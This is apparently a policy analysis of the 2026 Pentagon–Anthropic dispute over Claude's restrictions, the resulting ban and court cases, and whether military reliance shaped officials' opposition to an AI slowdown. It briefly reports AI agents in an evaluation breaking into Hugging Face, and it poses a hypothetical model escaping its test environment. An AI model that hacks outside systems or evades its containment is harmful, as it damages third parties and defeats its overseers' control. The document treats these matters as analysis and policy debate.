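In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, meaning attacks that AI carries out without human involvement. The most detailed public account of the talks is *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in one of two lawsuits that Anthropic later filed.

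Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that surveillance law was written before AI made new kinds of surveillance possible. An agency might lawfully buy location records from many companies and have a model combine them into a file on every person, which once took too many analysts to be practical. He also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to attack targets on its own. Even with these two limits, Anthropic's terms already gave the military a lot of room, including to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. The Pentagon had accepted both limits for as long as it had used Claude, and had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

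The Pentagon objected to a company having any say over lawful operations. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include "any lawful use" wording in every contract for AI services. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, later testified that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A commander facing a swarm of incoming drones might not have time for a phone call. Thayer (2026) made a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. He wrote that a vendor that keeps control over lawful uses of a mission-critical system creates uncertainty for the people who depend on it.

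This is a strong argument about who should decide how a democracy fights, but a weaker description of how Claude worked. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical way to enforce its usage policy, so the software would have kept running even if a commander had broken the contract by ignoring the policy.

### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners.

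Hegseth also made the opposite threat, saying he might force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government make companies put its orders first. For this threat, Lin's order relies on a sworn account by Anthropic's head of policy, who attended the meeting, and the government did not dispute it.

It makes sense to ban Claude if the military can replace it, and to compel its supply if not. Hegseth may only have been bargaining, but his threat of compulsion suggests how a government might treat a developer it could not replace. If such a developer decided on its own to withdraw a model for safety reasons, officials could try to make it keep supplying the model. It is less clear whether the law could also make a company train a new one.

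Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and other heavy users six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The government usually reserves this label for companies it suspects of ties to hostile states, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026).

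OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours. Scientific American reported that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms but, after protests from staff and the public, added limits on surveillance much like those Anthropic had wanted. The Pentagon thus seems to have accepted from OpenAI something close to one of the conditions it had expelled Anthropic over.

The Pentagon also kept negotiating after Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 4 Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." A day later the Pentagon announced that the designation was "effective immediately", as Fortune (2026) reported. Its chief information officer gave military organizations 180 days, until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products from all systems.

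The six-month phase-out is evidence that the Pentagon depended on Claude. Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during that period, a threat he would not have needed if the Pentagon could have switched Claude off that evening. Civilian agencies stopped using Claude much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. These agencies probably used Claude mainly for office work, whereas the Pentagon had it inside Maven, on networks where every new model needs testing and approval.

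The earlier formula helps explain the delay. When no substitute is ready, *s* is zero and a ban on one vendor does as much harm as a service shutdown. If Claude handled every task that relied on frontier models, then with the same invented numbers, an overnight ban would have done 20 points of harm, and a ban that took effect once substitutes were ready would have done 2. Officials who valued the ban at 10 points would therefore have rejected an immediate cutoff and accepted a gradual one.

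### Replacing Claude during a war

The war with Iran and the ban both began at the end of February. Capital Brief, citing the Washington Post, reported that Claude, used through Maven, remained a key part of the campaign. *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) cites a CBS News report that also said the military was using Claude in the war.

On March 17 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use in the Iran operations. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that work to install other language models had begun. On Stanley's timetable, the move could not have started before mid-April, and the 38-day strike campaign was over by then if it began with the war. The Pentagon has therefore shown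 only that it can replace a model after a campaign of that intensity, and has yet to show that it can do so during one.

Progress over the next few months is hard to follow. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported in June that the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems. On September 10, Michael said about 90 percent of the work had moved, Maven had switched "months ago", and the rest would follow by the end of the month. The best evidence that the Pentagon finished is a Korean report, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), which cites a BBC story of October 5. It says the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products, but had missed its target because Claude was part of so many systems.

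| Interval | Days |
|---|---|
| Trump's order (February 27) to the earliest start on Stanley's timetable (about April 17) | 49 |
| Trump's order to Michael's 90 percent statement (September 10) | 195 |
| Trump's order to the report that use had ended (October 5) | 220 |
| The Pentagon's deadline (September 1) to that report | 34 |

The two longest intervals are upper limits, because the Pentagon may have reached each point before anyone reported it. Maven probably took much less time. If "months ago" meant July or earlier, Maven's users changed models within about three months of the earliest possible start.

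Michael did not explain what the 90 percent measures. It could be the share of software programs, users or prompts, and these could differ widely. If nine of ten programs had switched but the tenth handled half of all prompts, only half of the prompts would have switched. Michael was also defending a policy he had helped create, and the Pentagon has published no comparison of the work before and after the change.

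The evidence about whether users wanted to switch is thin and mixed. The Maven users who Michael says preferred ChatGPT were probably comparing a new ChatGPT with an old Claude. A delivered copy of Claude does not change, and the Pentagon presumably stopped installing new versions after the ban. The official who told Vincent about working faster with Claude at home blamed government systems more than the models on them. Neither account shows how much quality the military lost or gained.

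The ban also imposed costs on contractors. Their trade associations told Lin's court that members had lost contracts and might have to re-engineer products they sold to the government. One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. According to accounts reposted online, the Air Force told its contractors to remove Anthropic software by September 1, then reversed the instruction within a month. Reposts are weak evidence, and even if these are accurate, the Air Force could have reversed the instruction because of a court ruling, not because Claude was hard to do without.

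### Two courts, two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Lin's case concerned a defense procurement law that defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. She suspended the government's measures on March 26, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism of the government, and had given the company no fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

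By then the government had abandoned its main technical argument. A four-page memo by Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of an operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government did not contradict this. Its lawyers argued instead that a future version might contain hidden flaws. At a hearing in July they called AI models "staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). But they conceded that Claude was no more likely to have such flaws than other companies' models. Replacing Claude with ChatGPT would therefore reduce the risk only if the Pentagon had a better reason to trust OpenAI.

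The other case, in the federal appeals court in Washington, concerned a 2018 law on supply-chain security. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains "vital AI technology" in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

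On September 25 the appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority cited the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. The majority concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which she presumably thought Anthropic did not meet.

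Katsas was especially worried that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This does not quite contradict Lin's finding that Anthropic could not shut Claude down, because a model's training can make it refuse a request even if nobody outside can reach it. The Pentagon can test a model for such refusals on its intended tasks before deploying it. In the 2025 incident that the government cited most often in Lin's court, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using Claude's ordinary commercial version, which has more safeguards than the version for national security work.

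Because Anthropic had no access to deployed copies of Claude, they would also keep working through a dispute between the company and the Pentagon. The Pentagon said it was removing Anthropic partly to avoid interruption by a supplier, but its cloud-only arrangement with OpenAI, one of the replacements, may leave it more exposed to such an interruption.

The Pentagon could have finished removing Claude even if it had lost both cases, because Lin's orders left it free to choose other suppliers. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. The military ban stands unless the appeals court intervenes. Lin's ruling still blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that contractors avoid all business with Anthropic.

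Both laws concern what the government buys. They gave the Pentagon no power over Anthropic's research, and the company announced Mythos 39 days after Trump's order.

### The Mythos exception

Anthropic introduced Mythos on April 7 through Project Glasswing, which uses the model to defend computer systems. Anthropic briefed senior officials before making the model available outside the company, and later gave some government partners access. On April 17 Amodei discussed possible cooperation with White House officials. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, and NASA had begun using Mythos.

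The NSA was adopting a new Anthropic product when the Pentagon was supposed to be phasing the company out. This did not break the Pentagon's removal deadline, which was still more than four months away. In August Lin wrote that the government was still discussing work with Mythos in several sensitive areas, and she took this as a sign that officials did not really fear sabotage. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, also found the administration divided over Anthropic in early September. 정 does not mention the NSA, so it is unclear whether the agency stopped using Mythos in October along with the rest of the Pentagon.

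The most likely explanation is that no other developer offered a model as good when Mythos appeared. A slightly worse model is usually good enough to summarize a report, but in cybersecurity the best model may find a flaw that the second-best misses, and an enemy with a better model might find it first. An agency that defends classified networks therefore has a strong reason to want the best model available, even from a company its department has banned.

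The NSA can't have been locked in to Mythos, because the model was new. The agency wanted the model's new ability, which corresponds to *g* (the value of further progress) in the earlier formula, not to *a* (the share of work that already relies on AI). User counts and contract ceilings would not have revealed this reason for officials to oppose a training halt. The exception may not last, because the NSA will have less reason to use Anthropic's model as other developers catch up in cybersecurity, but it will probably want the next advance just as much.

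### Replacing a supplier and doing without AI

In September Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, whether or not it had a dispute with Anthropic, and the events of 2026 support him. If Maven had already been running ChatGPT in February, the Pentagon could have dropped Claude from it much sooner, and Hegseth would have had less reason to threaten Anthropic with compulsion. Keeping several models takes more work, since officials must test and approve each one and users must learn its weaknesses. For systems that affect combat, that extra work seems minor compared with seven months of dependence on a company that the Pentagon had publicly called a threat.

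His advice works only if the suppliers are unlikely to fail at the same time. OpenAI ended up with limits on surveillance similar to Anthropic's, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed court briefs in Anthropic's support. If staff at every developer insisted on the same restriction, a second or third supplier would not help the Pentagon much.

The government's treatment of Anthropic also counts against the idea that it will protect every leading developer as a national champion. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and officials went ahead anyway. They could do so because Anthropic's rivals were ready to take the work. A government could punish one company and still protect the industry.

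The Pentagon's motive also makes this case less comparable to a halt. It accepted months of disruption so that it could use AI with fewer restrictions, and it might not accept the same disruption for a safety measure that left it with less AI.

Six months' notice would also be less useful in a service shutdown, because the Pentagon could not spend those months testing and installing other companies' models.

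The strongest sign that the Pentagon depended on the technology is that it kept using Claude in Maven while it waited for replacements, in the middle of a war, even though it officially considered the model a danger to its own forces. It could have removed Claude in March and planned operations without a language model for a few months. Officials may have judged that working without any frontier model would be worse. Or, as Lin concluded from their continued talks with Anthropic, they may never have believed that Claude was dangerous. In that case they would have seen little risk in keeping it, and their decision is much weaker evidence of how badly they needed it.

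## Have officials opposed a slowdown because of military reliance?

US officials were already rejecting calls to pause AI two years before the Pentagon signed its first contracts with frontier developers. Their main reason was rivalry with China, and it was still their main reason in September 2026, when the heads of several of those companies asked for a slowdown themselves. None of the officials who responded to that request is known to have said that the military could not manage without the companies' models. Military reliance may have strengthened some officials' opposition, but their public statements don't show it.

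### The Pentagon's answer in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 itself, then OpenAI's best model, would have stayed in use.

John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, rejected a pause on AI at a conference on May 24. "No," he said. "Not at the Department of Defense, not the intelligence community." According to Demarest (2023), in *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*, his reason was that a pause risked ceding leadership in AI to China or Russia.

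Sherman had almost no frontier AI to lose, since GPT-4 was ten weeks old and the Pentagon did not set up its first task force on generative AI until that August. The Pentagon did have many other AI projects. Demarest cites government auditors, who counted at least 685 in early 2021, some tied to major weapons. But the letter would not have affected these, because software that helps an armored vehicle navigate takes far less computing to train than GPT-4 did.

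He also seems to have answered a request the letter didn't make. The letter was addressed to developers, and the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were not known to be training anything larger than GPT-4, so they had nothing to pause. He may have taken the letter as a call to stop adopting AI, or wanted to make a point about China. Either way, he could reject a training halt without working out what his department would lose from one.

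The Biden administration, in which Sherman served, supported some restraint. That October, President Biden ordered developers to report safety tests on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Officials can oppose a pause without opposing regulation, a distinction that matters again in 2026.

### France protected Mistral before its army bought from it

In November 2023, as the European Union was finishing its AI Act, France joined Germany and Italy in resisting binding rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. The three governments wanted developers to follow codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. Three researchers had founded Mistral, France's rising developer, in Paris that spring. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised the company, held shares in it and lobbied against strict rules. After negotiators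 agreed on the law in December, President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented.

Mistral's defense business came after the dispute over the AI Act. It announced a partnership with Helsing, a German company that makes military AI, in February 2025. The French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement to use Mistral's models in January 2026, more than two years after the dispute. The Act also does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so the French army could have used such systems regardless of the rules for civilian ones.

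France therefore acted as the argument about military contracts predicts, but before it had a contract with Mistral. Its government had already decided that the company mattered to the country, and bought from it later. If the same is true in the United States, a Pentagon contract may be a sign that officials already value a developer, and canceling the contract would not make them value the developer less.

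The comparison is limited because rules on testing and documentation are far milder than a halt, and France eventually gave way. EU ambassadors unanimously approved the Act in February 2024, with binding duties for the largest models. Protecting a national champion delayed and softened the regulation but did not prevent it. France might have held out longer if its army had been using Mistral's models every day, but there is no evidence for this in the episode.

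### The same officials before and after the contracts

A better test of reliance would compare the same officials before and after their government adopted the models. That comparison is nearly possible for President Trump and Vice President JD Vance. Trump revoked Biden's reporting order on the day he returned to office in January 2025. The next month, Vance told a summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The CDAO signed its first agreement with OpenAI four months later.

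By September 2026 the military was using commercial models heavily, and Vance's position sounded much the same as before. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump's language was also stable. His June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), attributes American leadership partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation" with burdensome regulation, and he used "stifle" again in September.

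This is a rough test. Claude had been available on Palantir's secret-level platform since November 2024, so reliance in early 2025 was low but not zero. Also, neither man commands a headquarters that would have to plan its operations differently. A colonel whose staff uses Maven all day might well have changed her mind between 2025 and 2026, but colonels don't usually state their views on AI policy publicly.

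Pentagon officials were talking about an AI race before most of the military's frontier AI deployments, and they used the race to justify those deployments. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy ordering the military to become an "AI-first" force. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, objects that the strategy takes an AI arms race for granted instead of arguing that one exists. When Hegseth signed it, GenAI.mil was a month old and Claude was the only frontier model on classified networks.

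However, the sentence Singh quotes is about engineering. It requires systems designed for "component replacement at commercial velocity", meaning the military should be able to swap in new parts as fast as companies release them. This design makes it easier to drop a supplier. It also depends on companies continuing to release new models, which the strategy aimed to deploy within 30 days of their public release. A department organized around that target is buying future models as well as current ones. Under a training halt, it would keep the models it had but get much less use from the fast replacement it had paid for.

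The strategy also stated that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment (AI that does not reliably do what its makers intended). That is close to an explicit position against a slowdown, but officials adopted it when very few military units could have depended on the models.

### The proposals of September 2026

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had left Anthropic, wrote in a series of posts that people in the industry believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade." One post drew more than 150 million views. On September 10, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, dismissed it as part of a "doom loop" that combined fears of unemployment, data centers and change in "one well-written tweet". According to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning* (2026), he thought the free market and cooperation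 among companies and with the government could limit the harms.

In June, Michael called the weaponization of models concerning and said that companies were responsible for protecting their models against exploitation (Stassis 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). He worries much more about people misusing models than about models acting on their own. An official with that view would see little benefit in a halt to weigh against its drawbacks, so he would oppose one even if the military had never bought a model.

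Two days after his remarks, the developers themselves called for a slowdown. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for one and warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX also said that development needed to slow. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers endorsed the idea within nine hours.

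Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, explain why no AI company wanted to slow down first, though any of them could have in theory. Each company feared the others, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and the White House did not want to lose its edge over China. The slowdown proposals therefore depended on the companies acting together and, to some extent, on government regulation. White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, described mixed reactions from policymakers around the world.

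Later that month, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's top AI officer, gave its clearest answer to the calls for a slowdown: "Unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach." Graham reported the remark together with a count of GenAI.mil's users. A country that disarms gives up weapons it already has, but a slowdown in training would take nothing away from Stanley's users. The United States would lose only some of its future lead, and only if rivals kept going.

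His wording also seems to leave room for a slowdown that China joined. But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on October 2 that Trump had refused to cooperate with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with President Xi Jinping. If rivalry were the only obstacle, an offer to restrain both sides should have appealed to him. Trump may have doubted that China would keep its word, or thought that the United States would win the race and had no reason to call it off. Or he may have cared more about economic growth than about China. Any of these explanations could be true even if the military did not rely on AI.

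The September proposals fit poorly with iron triangle theory, which predicts that contractors will lobby against a halt. OpenAI and SpaceX had agreements to run their models on the Pentagon's classified networks, yet their leaders asked for a slowdown and officials resisted. The contracts did not deter the leaders, perhaps because the sums were so small compared with their companies' other revenue.

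The companies' motives for endorsing a joint slowdown are uncertain. It would let the leading companies keep their positions while spending less to defend them, and endorsing it carries little risk when the White House is likely to refuse. Still, officials did not need contractors to persuade them to oppose a slowdown.

### What the accord and the order required

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

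1. Internal controls to monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same check independently.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure that repairs happen.

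Suppose a model in training tries to reach a computer outside its test environment. The controls should detect the attempt, the internal team and the auditor should each check whether other attempts went unnoticed, and the board committee should make sure the company closes the gap. Training could continue throughout. A repair that took weeks might cause a delay, but Mascellino reports no terms that limit how fast or how large a model may grow, or that address military use.

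Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The accord leaves open the possibility of later laws or regulations.

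Whether a company supplied the military did not determine whether it signed. Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI's owner, SpaceX, were among the Pentagon's eight classified suppliers, but Meta was not. A federal appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk only four days earlier, yet the White House was willing to treat Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a partner in AI safety.

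The executive order Trump signed the same day, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), only changes what agencies call AI, so it has even less to do with the pace of AI development. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the legal definition stays the same for now and that existing contracts are exempt, so the Pentagon did not have to rewrite its agreements with developers.

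The accord shows some change in the administration's position. In early 2025 the administration was removing safety requirements, and by September 2026 the president was asking for outside audits and boardroom oversight. The military's use of the models grew enormously in between. If reliance were the main influence on policy, we would expect the government to have become more hostile to restraint over that period. Instead, it became slightly less hostile to safety controls, though its position on the pace of development did not change. Audits do not threaten the supply of better models, so we cannot tell from the accord whether officials protect that supply for the military's sake or for other reasons.

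### The Pentagon kept OpenAI after the July break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The incident gave the Pentagon a chance to show how it treats a supplier whose products have behaved dangerously.

The Pentagon had already planned to expand its use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI had announced in February that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, and DefenseScoop (2026) still listed the addition as pending in June. Edwards reported that Stanley said in early July that the department would add models to the platform and put them on more highly classified networks. ChatGPT went live on August 31, at most two months after the break-in. The Pentagon is not publicly known to have suspended any OpenAI service, and in September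 Michael said that Maven users had received ChatGPT well.

The White House did respond, though mostly in private. On August 5, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House was developing secret safety measures with the companies, while lawmakers criticized its approach as ad hoc. The companies were pitching ideas to keep receiving federal contracts. Apparently they thought the contracts might be at risk, which gave the government a way to demand safety work from them. The contracts could therefore have made restraint easier if officials had used them that way.

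The Pentagon expelled Anthropic partly because it feared the company might disable a model during an operation, which Anthropic never did. By contrast, the Pentagon expanded its use of OpenAI's models after OpenAI's agents had attacked an outside organization.

Reliance could explain this. In July the Pentagon was replacing Claude, and ChatGPT was one of the two models known to have taken over in Maven. Suspending OpenAI would have left Grok as the only confirmed replacement there. The department had just spent months trying to end its dependence on one supplier and would not want to depend on one again. It also had a September 1 deadline to meet.

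Another explanation is that the Pentagon cares more about control than about accidents. On September 10 Michael said the military must be able to use software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way". Anthropic had refused this condition, and OpenAI had accepted it, at least in large part. If this explanation is right, OpenAI's standing depended on its contract terms, which a break-in during a test did not affect.

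Officials may also have judged that the danger from the agents in the July evaluation did not extend to ChatGPT on GenAI.mil. Those agents could run commands and work together over long periods, while ChatGPT on GenAI.mil was mainly an assistant for office work and could not receive requests from other software. An agency could reasonably keep the assistant while worrying about the agents, though this reasoning would be weaker for classified systems with more freedom to act.

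The emphasis on control is the simplest explanation for both the harsh treatment of Anthropic and the mild treatment of OpenAI. But reliance could also explain the treatment of OpenAI, and officials have not given their reasons. That treatment is probably the best candidate for a 2026 decision in which military reliance protected a developer. Even so, the decision concerned OpenAI's place in the Pentagon's systems, and nobody had proposed that the Pentagon respond by stopping the company from training models. Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, told Huamani and Chan that people tolerate significant AI failures in a way they would never tolerate airline crashes, and the Pentagon was far from the only one to do so.

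### Exemptions for military models

Exemptions in draft laws could reveal more than speeches, because an agency seeking one has to say which activities it wants to protect. Three proposals in Congress would regulate frontier developers: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. According to Transformer, a publication on AI policy, all three would let the government block dangerous models, and the SAFE AI draft would also let it require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It is unclear whether any of them exempts models built for the military, or whether the Pentagon or its contractors have asked for an exemption.

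The form of any request would matter more than its existence. Consider three versions:

- An exemption for models already running on military networks would protect current operations. It would be good evidence that officials feared losing something they relied on.
- An exemption for training new models in government data centers would protect future progress. It would fit a fear of China at least as well as reliance on current models.
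- An exemption for any company that supplies the Pentagon would protect the companies, since they sell nearly the same models to everyone. It would be the clearest sign that a military contract had become a shield against regulation.

The EU's exemption is closest to the first kind, because it depends on what a system is used for. If a developer sells to an army, the Act still applies to its civilian products.

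Congress also faces pressure to restrict the military's use of AI. In October 2026 the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged legislators to tighten existing limits by adding safety, ethical and legal safeguards for military AI to the yearly defense policy bill. These safeguards would restrict what soldiers do with models but not the training of models, so a Pentagon campaign against them would be weak evidence of its attitude to a halt.

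### The reasons officials gave

The public statements can be sorted by the loss that each official wanted to avoid.

| Date | Official or document | Stated reason | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Sherman | A pause would cede leadership to China or Russia | Rivalry |
| Late 2023 | French government | Strict rules would hold back European developers | Protecting companies |
| February 2025 | Vance | Excessive regulation could kill the industry | Protecting companies |
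| January 2026 | Hegseth's AI strategy | The military is in an arms race and must move fast | Rivalry |
| June 2026 | Trump's order | Regulation would stifle the innovation that keeps the US ahead | Rivalry and protecting companies |
| September 2026 | Michael | The warnings are exaggerated | Disputes the danger |
| September 2026 | Stanley | Slowing down alone would be disarmament | Rivalry |
| September 2026 | Trump | AI will eclipse the Industrial Revolution and must not be stifled | Protecting companies |

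The reasons officials gave for opposing a slowdown do not include the loss of current military operations, probably because nobody who proposed a slowdown in September was threatening to interrupt service. Officials might also avoid mentioning reliance because enemies would learn what to attack and suppliers would learn that they can charge more. But they spoke about it quite openly during the dispute over Claude, when they feared an interruption of service.

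No one with influence has asked officials for a service shutdown, so the table can't show how they would respond. Their silence is not evidence that they would accept a shutdown if one became necessary.

The categories are also not fully separate. Stanley's disarmament comparison makes most sense if AI is already a weapon, and by September it was part of how the United States fought. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that the war with Iran showed that AI is now central to American warfighting. Stanley could therefore point to AI's use in a war, while Sherman, three years earlier in 2023, was defending a lead in a technology that might matter one day.

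### Did reliance add anything?

The case that military reliance has led officials to oppose a slowdown is that once a military uses AI in combat, a rival's better model directly threatens its troops, so the fear of China grows with use. Michael argued in September that relying on a model behind the frontier would put troops at a disadvantage, which makes sense only for a force that relies on such models. The National Security Agency reportedly wanted Anthropic's new Mythos model enough to use it while the Pentagon was expelling the company. The government also faced more pressure to slow down in 2026 than in 2023, when it was turning down an open letter. By 2026, AI agents had attacked real organizations, and the people who built them were asking for help in slowing down. Officials who still refused may have had more at stake than before.

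The timing is evidence against military reliance as the reason. Sherman refused before the Pentagon had frontier models, France resisted before its army had Mistral's, and Trump and Vance opposed safety rules before the 2025 contracts. Their reasons stayed the same while the number of military personnel who had used commercial models grew from almost none to more than 1.5 million. The officials who refused in 2026 also had motives that would have been enough without reliance: the industry was worth trillions of dollars, the president saw AI dominance as part of his legacy, and the research chief did not believe the warnings. The greater pressure of 2026 did still produce the accord.

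Neither case is decisive, because a public refusal doesn't show how strongly an official opposes a halt. An official who said "No" in 2023 would give the same answer in 2026 even if his opposition had grown. We could detect the change only if officials were willing to give up more to avoid a halt, or if someone who had been open to one turned against it after adopting the models. No such person is publicly known in the US government.

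Officials would very likely have opposed a training halt in 2026 even without the contracts. Military reliance on AI probably strengthened their opposition a little, mainly by making a lead over China seem more valuable to the Pentagon, and this effect could grow if the military uses AI in more wars. Reliance may have mattered more in the decision to keep OpenAI after July, when the Pentagon had few tested alternatives. If China agreed to a slowdown that the United States could verify, rivalry would be a much weaker objection, and the Pentagon's response would show how much its own use of AI mattered.

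## What happened when other products the armed forces relied on were restricted?

The US military has previously had to give up products it relied on. Congress took almost ten years to end military launches that used a Russian rocket engine, but only about six months to end orders for the F-22, the Air Force's best fighter. A treaty stopped the production of halon, a gas that puts out fires in tanks and helicopters, yet the Army expects to need its stocks until 2050. In July 2026 the Pentagon was still getting rid of a toxic firefighting foam that Congress had told it to stop using by October 2024. The military got delays or exemptions in three of these cases because it relied on the products, but none of the restrictions has been overturned so far.

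These four cases were chosen as examples of what can happen, so they can't be used to estimate how often it does. They may also make restrictions look easier than they are. All four are well documented because someone kept pursuing the restriction. A proposal that officials dropped as soon as the military objected would be hard to find.

### A Russian rocket engine

The RD-180, a Russian engine, powers the Atlas V, one of two rocket families that carried US military satellites in the early 2010s. United Launch Alliance (ULA), a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, built both. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Space Launch at a Crossroads*, the use of a Russian engine dates back to the Soviet collapse, when US officials feared that Russian missile expertise would spread to hostile countries. The program originally planned to make the engine jointly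 with the Russians, but later settled for buying engines and keeping about two years' supply. A RAND study warned about the dependence in 2006 and federal auditors raised it again in 2011, without effect. By 2016, the engine had powered 68 successful launches in a row.

In 2014 the United States imposed sanctions over Russia's incursions into Ukraine. Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister who oversaw exports of the engine, replied that Russia would deliver more engines only if it had guarantees that they would launch civilian payloads. Russia did not carry out the threat, but Congress still responded with a provision in the 2015 defense act that generally barred new military launch contracts that used Russian engines, with an exception for five that ULA had bought before the crisis.

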